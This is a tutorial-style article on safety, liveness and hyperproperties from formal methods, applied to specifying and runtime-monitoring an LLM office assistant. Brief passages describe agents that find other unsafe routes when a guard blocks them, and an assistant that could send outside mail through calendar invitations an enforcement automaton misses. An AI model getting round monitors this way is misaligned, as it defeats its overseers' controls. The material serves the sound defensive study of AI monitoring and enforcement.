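# Safety, Liveness and Hyperproperties as a Classification of AI Specifications

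## What a specification says about a system's runs

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Researchers in formal methods, who write specifications in mathematics and try to prove that systems meet them, classify requirements by the evidence needed to show a violation. A requirement is a safety property if a finite piece of a single run is always enough, and a liveness property if no finite piece ever is. A hyperproperty is a requirement that calls for comparing several runs. Leslie Lamport described safety and liveness in 1977, for programs in which several processes run at once. Researchers have since applied the classification to neural networks and to agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to call and in what order. A requirement's class affects whether an operator can catch a violation by watching the system, and whether a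 guard can stop one.

### Traces and systems

An office assistant built on a language model might read its owner's calendar, propose meeting slots to people who ask for them, and send mail. At any moment the assistant is in some state, which *Liveness*, a session of Lamport's online tutorial, defines as an assignment of values to variables. Here the variables would include the calendar entries, the unsent mail and the unanswered requests. A trace is the sequence of states in one run, or the sequence of actions the system performs during it. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) allows either reading.

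Traces may be infinite. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat every execution as an infinite sequence of states, and represent a program that stops by repeating its final state forever. Lamport concedes that nothing runs forever, but infinite traces are still a useful idea, as is the set of all integers, which nobody can write out in full. An observer only ever sees a finite beginning of an infinite trace, called a prefix.

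For an agent, the trace is usually a log of tool calls. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the step's position in the run. It shows two runs of a coding agent that received the same prompt and gave the same answer, but the agent searched and read files in one run and retrieved nothing in the other. This difference appears in the traces, but a test that checks only final answers would miss it. The choice of what to record also matters, since a log that lists emails but omits approvals cannot be used to check whether anyone approved an email.

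A system can produce many traces, because its inputs vary, events arrive in different orders, and a language model usually makes some random choices as it generates text. Formal methods therefore model a system as the set T of all traces it could produce. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set P of acceptable traces, and a program has the property when every trace it can produce is in P (T ⊆ P). Under this definition, whether a trace is acceptable does not depend on the system's other traces. Some requirements people would like to place on an assistant do not fit this definition, as two of the examples below show.

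### Always, eventually, next and until

The usual notation for requirements on single traces is linear temporal logic, which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. It adds four operators to ordinary logic. In the table, p and q stand for statements that are true or false at each point of a trace.

| Operator | Holds at a point of the trace when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always, □p | p holds there and at every later point | The assistant never deletes a calendar entry. |
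| eventually, ◇p | p holds there or at some later point | The assistant sends the weekly summary at some time. |
| next, X p | p holds at the following point | The assistant's next step is a log entry. |
| until, p U q | q holds there or later, and p holds at every point before that | The assistant keeps a slot free until the invitee replies, and the reply does come. |

The operators can be combined. For example, □(request → ◇answer) means that every request is eventually answered. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, call this the response pattern and count it among the most common in practice. They also point out that the logic has no formula for "it is always possible for the robot to reach location D", because that concerns what the robot could have done as well as what it did.

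### Four requirements and the evidence against them

Suppose the owner of the assistant wants it to meet four requirements.

- R1: No mail goes to an outside address without prior approval.
- R2: The assistant eventually answers every request.
- R3: The slots it offers do not depend on why a slot is busy.
- R4: The probability of a harmful disclosure within a year is at most one in a million.

R1 has been broken if a log, which may be only ten lines long, ends with a mail to an outside address and contains no earlier approval of that mail. Approval the next morning doesn't undo the violation, because R1 requires approval before the mail is sent. Rules of this form are common for agents. *VIGIL* (2026), which covers enforcing the specifications that come with agent skills, lists as a typical constraint that an action may occur only after a specific guard.

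Even a rule as simple as R1 is easy to formalize incorrectly. The formula "no outside mail until approval" gets it wrong in two ways. The until operator requires that approval eventually comes, so an assistant that never writes to outsiders and never asks for approval would violate the formula. The formula would also allow every mail after the first approval. A correct version has to tie each mail to its own approval and refer to earlier entries in the log. Language models often make such mistakes when they translate rules into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

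R2 follows the response pattern, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) has almost the same example, an agent that should eventually respond to every high-priority request. Suppose a colleague asked for a slot thirty days ago and the log contains no reply. R2 sets no deadline, and the assistant could still reply on day thirty-one, so the log does not prove that R2 was violated. The same would be true after three hundred days. Someone who knows how the program works may be able to infer that it will never reply, as Lamport notes, but watching the run is not enough to establish this. Once the run is over, a missing reply does prove a violation, because no reply can still come. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check "eventually" rules only on completed traces.

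If R2 read "within two working days", an observer would know at the end of the second day whether the assistant had failed. The same is true of any deadline, however long. According to Lamport, a finite observation can refute even the claim that something happens in less than a billion years. He still defends requirements without deadlines, because he thinks modelling real time is seldom worth the effort and because an algorithm that never finishes would miss any deadline. For an office assistant, the version with a deadline is probably the better requirement, provided somebody is willing to choose the deadline.

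A single log cannot show whether the assistant violated R3. Suppose the owner has a medical appointment on Tuesday morning, and the assistant offers a client nothing before the following week. Whether this violates R3 depends on what the assistant would have offered if the owner had a staff meeting that morning instead. To find out, a tester needs a second run with the same request and the same busy hours but a different reason for them. If the offered slots differ, the two logs together are evidence against R3, and both can be short. The records rarely contain this second run, since the owner had only one appointment that morning, so the tester has to stage it. Randomness in the language model can also produce different offers from identical inputs, so the tester must either hold the random choices fixed or repeat both runs many times and compare how often each slot is offered.

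R4 limits a probability, so one bad run does not refute it. Even an event with a chance of one in a million can happen in the first week. Evidence has to come from the frequency of disclosures over many runs, or from a calculation based on a model of the assistant and its surroundings. If a hundred thousand copies of the assistant each worked independently for a year at exactly the limit R4 allows, the expected number of disclosures would be 0.1, and the chance of three or more would be less than one in five thousand. Three disclosures would therefore be strong evidence, though not proof, that the assistant exceeds the limit.

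Showing that R4 holds takes far more data. Even with no disclosures, a tester would need about three million assistant-years of data to claim with 95 percent confidence that the limit is met. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a comparable example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. The paper concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That conclusion is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of completing its first million without a failure. The paper adds a more serious reservation, that the conclusion no longer holds if conditions change, such as when human drivers start to drive more aggressively around these cars.

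### Proving, monitoring and enforcing

Once a requirement is precise, a developer can try to prove, before release, that every trace of the system meets it. In theorem proving, the developer constructs a mathematical argument; in model checking, a program searches all the runs of a model of the system. Proof is the only available method that covers runs nobody has seen. But somebody has to supply the model, and the result holds only as far as the model is accurate. The number of states also tends to explode as systems grow, and Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, gives this as the reason for leaving part of the checking until after deployment. For pipelines that contain a large language model, *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, considers it impractical at present to prove properties of the whole system and recommends complementing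 proof with checks on the running system.

A monitor performs such checks. It reads a trace as it grows, or a recorded one afterwards, and gives a verdict on that trace alone. This works even if the system's internals are unknown. Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor needs at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. After ten thousand properly approved mails, the verdict on R1 is still inconclusive, because the next mail may go out without approval. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* warns that "monitoring" has no settled meaning, and some authors use the term to include interfering with the system. In Leucker and Schallhart's narrower usage, a monitor detects violations but does not interfere with the run.

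An enforcement mechanism sits between the system and its surroundings and, as *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes it, suppresses, inserts or replaces events to turn an incorrect run into a correct one. For R1, it can hold back an outside mail until the approval arrives. R2 is harder to enforce, because blocking events cannot produce an answer. The mechanism would have to write the reply itself and decide when the assistant had taken too long. Cassar names two standards from the earlier literature. A sound mechanism always secures the requirement, and a transparent one leaves a well-behaved run unchanged, or at least equivalent. A filter that blocks all outgoing mail is sound for R1 but far from transparent.

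Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that agents complete their tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with agents that carry out transactions. A guard stopped 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the reviewers ask for a replication.

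### Two meanings of "safety"

In ordinary speech, an assistant is safe if it is unlikely to do harm. In formal methods, a requirement is a safety property if every violation appears in some finite prefix of a run that no continuation can repair. "The assistant never uses a semicolon" is therefore a safety property, although nobody is harmed when it fails. "The assistant eventually passes every emergency message to its owner" is not one, even though a failure could get somebody hurt. Sogokon and colleagues find the same mismatch in industry, where safety-critical requirements include eventually reaching a target state. In the literature on agents, Dantas and colleagues call any temporal-logic formula about a plan a "safety property", even one built on "eventually".

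An assistant that does nothing meets R1, R3 and R4, because it sends no mail, offers no slots and discloses nothing. It fails R2 in any run in which somebody makes a request. Lamport similarly notes that an algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section trivially satisfies mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never execute a critical section of their code at the same time.

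Dalrymple and colleagues also use "safety" in its ordinary sense in their 2024 account of "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches, and note in a footnote that they do not mean the strict sense of formal methods. Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings; for the office assistant, it might cover who reads a mail and what they can learn from it. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee, ideally a proof that others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Any of R1 to R4 could be the specification, but each would give the verifier a different task. For R1, it has to rule out every log that ends in an unapproved outside mail, and for R2, it has to show that nothing can delay an answer forever. R3 requires reasoning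 about pairs of runs, and R4 requires a world model that includes probabilities. The choice of specification also limits what a developer can do when no proof is available. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which counts existing guardrails for agents as instances of the guaranteed-safe programme, cites a result from 2000 that execution monitors, mechanisms that watch a run and halt it before a violation, can enforce only safety properties in the technical sense. A developer without a proof could therefore use such a monitor to enforce R1 but not R2.

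## Safety and liveness properties, 1977 to 1987

Two concurrent processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three can interleave in more than five trillion. A fault may occur in only a few of these orders, so testing is likely to miss it. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) wanted to prove such programs correct without checking each order.

Lamport built on a method that Robert Floyd had published ten years earlier for programs with a single process. Floyd proved separately that a program never stops with a wrong result (partial correctness) and that it does stop (termination). Few multiprocess programs are supposed to stop, so Lamport needed broader versions of both claims. In his wording, a safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. He didn't define either mathematically,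 but he kept them apart because the techniques for proving them were quite different. In his later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport credits Ed Ashcroft with the idea behind the safety proofs and admits that he "stole" the two names from Petri nets, an older graphical model of concurrent systems, where they mean something slightly different.

In one of Lamport's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and a consumer takes them out. If n is the number of messages in the buffer, the safety property is that 0 ≤ n ≤ b at all times, so the producer never writes into a full buffer and the consumer never reads from an empty one. The liveness property is that the numbers of messages sent and received grow without limit. To prove liveness, Lamport had to exclude runs in which one process never gets a turn. He didn't have to exclude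 them to prove safety, because a process that never runs cannot overfill the buffer.

### The definitions of 1985

Alpern and Schneider formalized these descriptions. Let S be the set of states, S\* the set of finite sequences of states and S^ω the set of infinite ones. For a trace σ, let σᵢ be the prefix of its first i states, and let αβ be the sequence α followed by β.

P is a safety property if, for every σ in S^ω:

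σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i ≥ 0 such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β in S^ω.

In words, every unacceptable trace has a bad prefix, after which no continuation is acceptable.

P is a liveness property if:

for every α in S\* there is a β in S^ω such that αβ ∈ P.

A liveness property is one for which every finite beginning has at least one acceptable continuation. Almost four decades later, *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (Beutner, Carral and colleagues, 2022) used the same definitions of safety and liveness in slightly different notation.

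The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one that the system could never produce. R2, the requirement that the assistant eventually answers every request, is therefore a liveness property. If we take any log, append an answer to each open request, and let nothing further happen, the resulting trace satisfies R2, even if the assistant has crashed and will never answer anyone. R2 is not a safety property, because a trace with one request that never gets an answer violates it without containing a bad prefix.

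R1, which requires approval before outside mail is sent, is a safety property because in any trace that violates it, the log up to and including the first unapproved mail is a bad prefix.

Alpern and Schneider also considered stricter definitions of liveness. One of them, "absolute liveness", requires that appending any acceptable trace to any finite beginning produce another acceptable trace. R2 would fail this test. A trace with no requests satisfies R2, but if we append it to a log with an open request, the combined trace does not. They rejected the stricter definition because they thought guaranteed service, which R2 demands, was plainly a liveness property. A looser definition would not work either. If some finite beginning had no acceptable continuation, the requirement would forbid that beginning, so it would be at least partly a safety property. They admitted that nobody can prove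 a definition of "good thing" correct, since the informal notion is too vague.

### Every trace property combines the two

Many requirements belong to neither class, but Alpern and Schneider's main theorem is that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, though the argument also works with prefixes alone.

The safety closure of P, written cl(P), is the set of traces whose prefixes each have some continuation in P. Different prefixes may need different continuations.

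First, cl(P) contains P. If σ is in P, each prefix of σ has a continuation in P, namely the rest of σ.

Second, cl(P) is a safety property. If σ is not in cl(P), then some prefix σᵢ has no continuation in P. Every trace that begins with σᵢ is therefore also outside cl(P), so σᵢ is a bad prefix for cl(P), as the definition of safety requires.

Third, cl(P) is the smallest safety property that contains P. Suppose Q is a safety property containing P, and some trace σ is in cl(P) but not in Q. Then σ has a prefix with no continuation in Q. That prefix has no continuation in P, because P lies inside Q. But σ is in cl(P), so every prefix of σ has a continuation in P, which is a contradiction.

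Now let L contain every trace that is in P together with every trace that is not in cl(P):

L = P ∪ ¬cl(P).

L is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, the resulting trace is in L. If it has none, no trace that begins with α is in cl(P), so all of them are in L.

Finally, intersect the two:

cl(P) ∩ L = (cl(P) ∩ P) ∪ (cl(P) ∩ ¬cl(P)) = P ∪ ∅ = P.

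This completes the proof. A finite log rules out P exactly when it rules out cl(P), so an observer could catch the system violating the cl(P) part of the requirement but not the L part.

The choice of safety closure matters here because not every way of splitting a property is useful. Alpern and Schneider's second theorem shows that if there are at least two states a and b, every property P is also the intersection of two liveness properties. The first is P plus all traces that end with a repeated forever, and the second is P plus all traces that end with b repeated forever. Both are liveness properties, since any finite sequence can continue with endless a's or endless b's. No trace ends in both ways, so the two sets have only P in common. Even R1, a pure safety property, can be split like this, but the split is of no use for checking it.

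In topological terms, the basic open sets are the sets of all traces that share a given prefix. Safety properties are the closed sets, whose complements are unions of basic open sets. Liveness properties are the dense sets, which have a member in every basic open set. Only the set of all traces is both closed and dense, so a property in both classes must hold for every trace. The conjunction of two safety properties is always a safety property, but the conjunction of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property. For example, "from some point on the assistant is always busy" and "from some point on it is always idle" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. Gordon Plotkin, who suggested the topological reading, disliked the definition of liveness for this reason.

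### "Until" and other formulas

A familiar requirement shows the split at work. Suppose the assistant must keep a slot free until the invitee replies, and the reply must come. With p for "the slot is free" and q for "the invitee has replied", this is p U q. It is the conjunction of two simpler requirements:

p U q = (p W q) ∧ ◇q.

The operator W, which can be read as "unless", means that p holds at every point before q first holds, or forever if q never does. The lecture slides *Formal Specification* (Tripakis, 2019) use the same decomposition.

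If the assistant gives the slot away on Wednesday and the invitee has not replied, the log up to Wednesday is a bad prefix for p W q, so the original formula is not a liveness property. If the slot stays free forever and no reply arrives, p W q holds but ◇q fails. No finite log is enough to show this failure, so the original formula is not a safety property either.

Here p W q is the safety closure of p U q, but ◇q is slightly stronger than the L in the proof. L also accepts a trace in which the assistant gives the slot away early and no reply ever comes, because p W q already excludes that trace. Intersecting either ◇q or L with p W q gives p U q, and ◇q is easier to read.

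The table applies the definitions to eight common formulas, assuming that p and q can each be true or false at any step. The classes match those in Tripakis's slides.

| Formula | Example for the assistant | Class | Bad prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| □p | No two meetings ever overlap. | safety | The log up to the first overlap |
| X p | The second entry in the log is a login. | safety | Two entries, the second of which is not a login |
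| □(p → X q) | A backup directly follows every deletion. | safety | A deletion followed by something else |
| p W q | The slot stays free unless the invitee replies. | safety | The log up to the loss of the slot, with no reply |
| p U q | The slot stays free until the invitee replies, and the reply comes. | neither | As for p W q, but some violations have none |
| ◇p | The assistant sends the summary at some time. | liveness | None |
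| □◇p | The assistant checks for new mail again and again, forever. | liveness | None |
| □(p → ◇q) | The assistant eventually answers every request (R2). | liveness | None |

### What a deadline changes

Like the earlier limit of two working days, a limit of 60 steps for each answer turns R2 from a liveness property into a safety property. A log with a request followed by 60 entries without an answer is then a bad prefix.

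A deadline also requires the specifier to decide what counts as a step. If the assistant starts to log each internal operation separately, it may use up its sixty steps before it has done anything useful, even though its behaviour towards colleagues is unchanged. Lamport's 1984 formal definition of safety assumed that repeating a state does not affect whether a trace is acceptable. A sixty-step deadline violates that assumption, but it is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, which does not assume this.

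Counting minutes avoids the dependence on the log, but the state then has to include a clock that keeps moving. In a trace where the clock stops at minute 59 and the assistant never answers, the deadline never passes. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) addresses this by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. If only traces on which time keeps progressing are considered, every missed deadline eventually shows up in the trace.

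Deadlines also make proofs harder. In 1977 Lamport sketched how to derive time limits for his liveness results. He needed a bound on how long each operation takes and a guarantee that every process gets a minimum amount of running time whenever a certain amount of real time passes. The resulting limit is a complicated function of these numbers and the program's structure. He doubted that such a simple approach could capture a real implementation. For an assistant that calls a language model over a network, the numbers would include the response time of an outside provider's server, and the developer would have to revise the proof whenever the provider made that response time worse.

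### Proving safety with an invariant

An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. To prove one by induction, a developer shows that it holds at the start and that no single step can make it false. This works however many orders the steps could occur in, because the proof considers one step at a time.

Take a small model of the assistant with three sets of outside mails, called approved, queued and sent. All three are empty at the start, and only these actions change them:

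- Approve m: the owner adds mail m to approved.
- Queue m: if m is in approved, the assistant adds it to queued.
- Send m: if m is in queued, the assistant moves it to sent.

In this model nobody can withdraw an approval, so R1 holds if sent ⊆ approved in every state. This statement is true, but a direct proof by induction fails. The statement holds in a state where one unapproved mail is queued and nothing has been sent, but sending that mail makes it false. Although the assistant can never reach that state, the statement alone does not exclude it.

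The remedy is to prove something stronger:

queued ∪ sent ⊆ approved.

The stronger statement, queued ∪ sent ⊆ approved, holds at the start because all the sets are empty. Approving a mail only enlarges approved. Queueing adds a mail to queued only if it is already in approved. Sending moves a mail from queued to sent, which leaves their union unchanged. No action can break the stronger statement, so it holds in every reachable state, and sent ⊆ approved follows from it.

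Finding the stronger statement is the creative part of such a proof, while checking it is routine. The check also exposes interference between processes. For example, letting the owner withdraw an approval while the mail was in the queue would break the invariant. The developer would have to remove the mail from the queue when the approval was withdrawn, or check the approval again at the moment of sending.

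Lamport's method treats interference in the same way. For each statement that one process relies on, the developer shows that no step of another process can make it false. Most steps do not touch the variables in question, which reduces the work. For his bakery algorithm, in which processes take numbers like customers in a shop, only 11 of the 418 possible combinations needed checking.

### Proving liveness with a decreasing measure

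An invariant cannot establish R2, because a system that takes no steps preserves every invariant. A developer needs a measure of how far the system is from its goal, with values that cannot decrease forever. The natural numbers have this property, and mathematicians call any ordering that has it well-founded. The developer also needs some assurance that the steps that reduce the measure will occur.

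Suppose the assistant keeps its requests in a queue. New requests join at the back, and each answering step answers the request at the front and removes it. Let d be the number of requests ahead of a particular request r. New requests join behind r, so they do not change d. An answering step reduces d by one if d is above zero, and answers r if d is zero. Request r therefore gets its answer after at most d + 1 answering steps.

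The model still allows a run in which new requests arrive forever and the assistant never takes such a step. The proof needs a fairness assumption to exclude this run. Weak fairness means that if a step stays possible from some point on, the system eventually takes it. As long as r is waiting, the queue is not empty, so an answering step stays possible. By weak fairness the assistant takes one, and then another if r is still waiting, until r has its answer. This proves R2 for the model.

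If urgent requests could jump the queue, new arrivals could increase d and the proof would fail, as it should, because an endless stream of urgent requests could keep r waiting forever. The argument also relies on safety properties, for instance that r never drops out of the queue before it is answered. Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (1982), show how to use such invariants in liveness proofs written in temporal logic. Lamport's 1977 method used a diagram with arrows from each statement to those that must follow it. In his note on the paper with Owicki, he writes that this method "never seemed practical", because formalizing an informal proof took too much work.

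Weak fairness is not always enough. If another program keeps locking and unlocking the calendar, and the assistant can answer only while the calendar is unlocked, the answering step repeatedly becomes possible but never stays possible. The developer must then assume strong fairness, under which the system eventually takes any step that becomes possible infinitely often. Lamport's tutorial describes the same situation with processes competing for a lock. Without strong fairness, a model checker finds a run in which one process waits forever.

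Both kinds of fairness are themselves liveness properties, so a proof of R2 that assumes fairness relies on whoever schedules the assistant's work to guarantee part of the liveness. If that scheduler can ignore the assistant forever, the proof does not establish R2.

In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1987), Alpern and Schneider connected these two methods to the formal definitions. They described properties with Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite traces, and showed that proving safety requires an invariant, while proving liveness requires a well-foundedness argument. The best reason to divide requirements into safety and liveness is that a requirement's class determines what kind of proof to look for.

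### The case against "eventually"

Critics have long complained that a requirement without a deadline has no practical content, because no observation could refute it. The organizers of the Beyond Safety workshop invited 25 researchers in April 2004 to spend three days on proving liveness, according to the workshop's *Letters to Participants*. In one of the position statements, collected as *Liveness Manifestos*, Hardi Hungar argues that a liveness property without a bound is useless in practice and one with a bound is a safety property, so no liveness property is useful in practice.

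Several other contributors sympathized with this view. Allen Emerson pointed out that promptness requirements for real-time systems are really safety properties, and Parosh Abdulla thought an engineer would not be satisfied to know that a program will terminate within a year. Lamport estimated that more than 90 percent of the errors in real systems violate safety properties. He concluded that someone writing proofs by hand should nearly always work on safety first.

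Hungar's second premise is correct, but the first is too strong. Although no log can refute R2, a model checker may find a loop that the assistant can repeat forever without answering. This finite loop gives the developer a specific fault to repair. Leaving out the deadline also lets developers look for such loops before they know how fast anything will run. Prasad Sistla's contribution to the manifestos describes processes on a computer whose scheduling policy is unknown. One can reasonably assume only that each process gets a turn infinitely often, and only liveness properties follow from that assumption. Moshe Vardi adds that "eventually" is easier to check than "within 100 steps".

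Checking liveness can also reveal that a model is wrong. Suppose a developer mistakenly models the assistant so that the sending action can never occur. R1 then holds trivially, so proving it will not reveal the mistake, but an attempt to prove that approved mails eventually go out will fail immediately. Lamport gives this as a reason for engineers to check liveness even if they care mostly about safety.

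Sometimes a property holds only without a deadline. Lamport's 1977 paper contains a small program that repeatedly subtracts one from a number n and stops at zero. It stops for every starting value, but no time limit holds for all of them. The assistant's queue is similar, because the model doesn't limit d, the number of requests ahead of r. The proof shows that if the assistant answers at least one request every two minutes while any are waiting, r gets its answer within 2(d + 1) minutes. To promise every colleague an answer within an hour, the owner would have to limit the queue to thirty requests and decide what to do with any that arrive when it is full.

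## What a monitor can detect and prevent, 2000 to 2018

Fifteen years after defining safety and liveness with Alpern, Fred Schneider asked in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only watches the steps of a running program and halts it when the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and the access checks in an operating system work this way. Compilers and theorem provers fall outside this class because they examine the program's text and can draw conclusions about runs that have not happened.

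### Why halting enforces only safety properties

The mechanism sees a single run, so its decision to halt can depend only on that run. Any policy it enforces must therefore be a trace property. It also cannot see the future. If the run so far is unacceptable, the program might stop at that point, so the mechanism cannot let it continue in the hope that a later step will put things right. Once it rejects a finite run, it must reject every continuation as well. And if it rejects an infinite run, it has to do so after finitely many steps. Let A be the set of runs the mechanism accepts, including finite ones. The last two conditions are then:

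τ ∉ A ⇒ τσ ∉ A for every continuation σ

σ ∉ A ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢ ∉ A

Every run outside A therefore has a finite prefix with no continuation in A. That prefix is a bad prefix, so A is a safety property.

Such a mechanism cannot enforce R2, the requirement that the assistant eventually answers every request. In Schneider's example from commerce, a mechanism can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service. It cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who stops has taken no forbidden step.

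Information flow fails the condition that the policy be a trace property. Whether a variable x influences a variable y in one run depends partly on the values y takes in other possible runs, which the mechanism cannot observe. R3 fails for the same reason, since it requires that the slots on offer not depend on why a slot is busy. Schneider notes in a footnote that mechanisms said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy. For R3, a stricter policy might be that the assistant never reads the reason for an appointment. This is a safety property that a guard can enforce, but the assistant could then no longer remind its owner what an appointment is for.

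### An automaton for R1

Schneider describes enforceable policies with security automata, each of which has a set of states, one or more starting states, and transitions labelled with the steps a program may take. Before the program takes a step, the enforcement mechanism checks for a matching transition from the automaton's current state. If there is one, the mechanism allows the step and the automaton moves to the new state; otherwise it halts the program. One of his examples has two states and forbids a program to send anything after it has read a file.

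R1, which allows an outside mail only with prior approval, needs a similar automaton for each mail m:

```
                      approve m
start --> [not approved] --------> [approved]
           |        ^               |      ^
           +--------+               +------+
           any step except          any step
           approve m and send m
```

The state "not approved" has no transition for "send m", so the mechanism halts an assistant that tries to send m before it is approved. To cover all mails at once, the automaton can keep a set A of approved mails. Each approval adds a mail to A, and the assistant may send an outside mail only if it is in A. The table shows a short run.

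| Next step | A before the step | What the mechanism does |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the calendar. | empty | allows it |
| The owner approves mail 1. | empty | records it, so A = {1} |
| The assistant sends mail 1 to a client. | {1} | allows it |
| The assistant sends mail 2 to a client. | {1} | halts the assistant |

Mail 2 is never sent. A monitor that only reads the log afterwards would also detect the violation, but only after the client had received the mail. Halting the whole assistant over one mail is drastic, and for R1 the monitor could just refuse the step and let the assistant do something else. Schneider found that allowing refusals as well as halts does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies.

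The automaton works only if the assistant cannot tamper with A and "send" covers every way of sending. According to Schneider, a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and the policy writer has to find them all. An assistant might create a calendar entry with an outside guest, which would cause the calendar service to email an invitation. If the automaton treats this step as calendar work, the assistant violates R1 even though the automaton has a transition for every step.

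### Computable tests and rewritten programs

Mahesh Viswanathan added to Schneider's three conditions the requirement that a computer be able to decide whether any finite run is acceptable. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, shows why this requirement matters. In its model the mechanism can read the program's text, so a test that did not have to be computable could determine at the first step whether the program will ever stop. Even "the program eventually halts" would then meet Schneider's three conditions, although no algorithm can decide this for all programs and no real monitor enforces it.

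Unlike a monitor, static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs. A monitor can enforce any policy that static analysis can decide, because it can run the same analysis at the program's first step. It can also enforce some policies that static analysis can't decide. For example, no analysis can decide for every program whether it will ever write to the boot sector of a disk, but a monitor can wait for an attempt and block it. Static analysis still has practical advantages. It doesn't slow the program down, and it finds problems before the program runs, so there is no half-finished work to undo.

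A third technique, program rewriting, changes a program before it runs and can enforce some policies that no monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues describe a directory with a secret file, where an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. This policy compares two runs, so watching one of them is not enough. A rewriter can enforce it by making every directory listing omit the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the rewriter doesn't need to determine which programs those are.

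The same technique works for R3. A developer could replace the reason for every busy slot with the word "busy" before the calendar reaches the part of the assistant that proposes slots. That part would then receive the same input from two calendars that differ only in their reasons, so its offers could not depend on the reasons. Unlike the ban on reading reasons, this leaves the rest of the assistant free to use them. The developer must still ensure that the reason cannot reach that part another way, for instance in an old mail about the appointment.

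### Holding actions back and inserting them

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied edit automata, which are monitors that can halt a program, suppress its actions or insert actions on its behalf. They required a monitor to be sound and transparent. Under these requirements, a monitor that can only halt programs enforces exactly the safety properties that a computer can check on finite runs and that the empty run satisfies.

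An edit automaton can also enforce some liveness properties. Consider the policy that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property because an audit can follow any finite run. To enforce it, the automaton holds back every action while the program continues as if each one had taken place. When the program performs the audit, the automaton releases all the actions in their original order. The automaton cannot force the program to perform an audit, but if the program never does, none of its actions take effect, and the policy allows this empty run.

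Ligatti and colleagues call the properties that this method can enforce renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. On an acceptable run, the automaton therefore always reaches another point where it can release what it has held back. Renewal properties include every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. The method covers everything an edit automaton can enforce without altering acceptable runs, except for cases where only one acceptable continuation remains and the automaton can compute it.

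R2 is not a renewal property. Suppose that a new request always arrives before the assistant has answered the previous one:

request 1, request 2, answer 1, request 3, answer 2, request 4, answer 3, …

Every request gets an answer, so the run satisfies R2. But from the first request onwards, at least one request is always open. An automaton that waited until no requests were open would hold back an acceptable run forever. Ligatti and colleagues found the same pattern in programs that open and close several resources.

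Holding actions back also requires that the program can continue without their real effects. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a mechanism cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out. This is a serious limit for an office assistant, because much of what it does depends on other people's replies. Inserting an action can also fail, for example if the action needs a secret key that the mechanism does not have.

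### Events a mechanism can see but not stop

In his discussion of security automata, Schneider noted that some safety properties are unenforceable. His example was a rule that limits the wait for a resource to a fixed number of seconds. A mechanism can't enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time continues to pass.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) added to the theory a distinction between controllable actions and only-observable ones. A mechanism can prevent a controllable action by halting the system before it happens. It can observe an only-observable action, such as a clock tick, but cannot prevent it.

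A mechanism that can observe clock ticks but not block them can enforce some timed policies and not others. It can enforce a policy that forbids logins for three time units after a failure, by counting ticks after each failure and blocking logins until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce a policy that requires a delivery within three time units of every request. After a request and three ticks, the delivery could still come before the next tick, so the mechanism has to allow the run. If a fourth tick comes next, the run violates the policy, and the mechanism cannot block that tick. Halting the system earlier would not help, because the clock would go on and the delivery would still be missing.

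Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a policy by halting the system if and only if the policy meets three conditions. The empty run must satisfy the policy, a computer must be able to decide which finite runs can still lead to an acceptable one, and every violating run must have a bad prefix that ends in a controllable action. If a policy is expressed as a finite automaton or a temporal-logic formula, developers can check whether it is enforceable before they deploy anything. The check can take a lot of computation, and formulas with explicit time limits require more in the worst case.

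The requirement that the assistant answer within two working days is therefore a safety property that halting does not enforce. A monitor can report the violation as soon as the second day ends, but halting the assistant on the first day only makes the violation certain. If the limit were sixty log entries, a mechanism could "enforce" it by halting the assistant after the fifty-ninth. Schneider made the same observation about a limit in execution steps. Such a mechanism would satisfy the wording of the requirement but leave the colleague without an answer.

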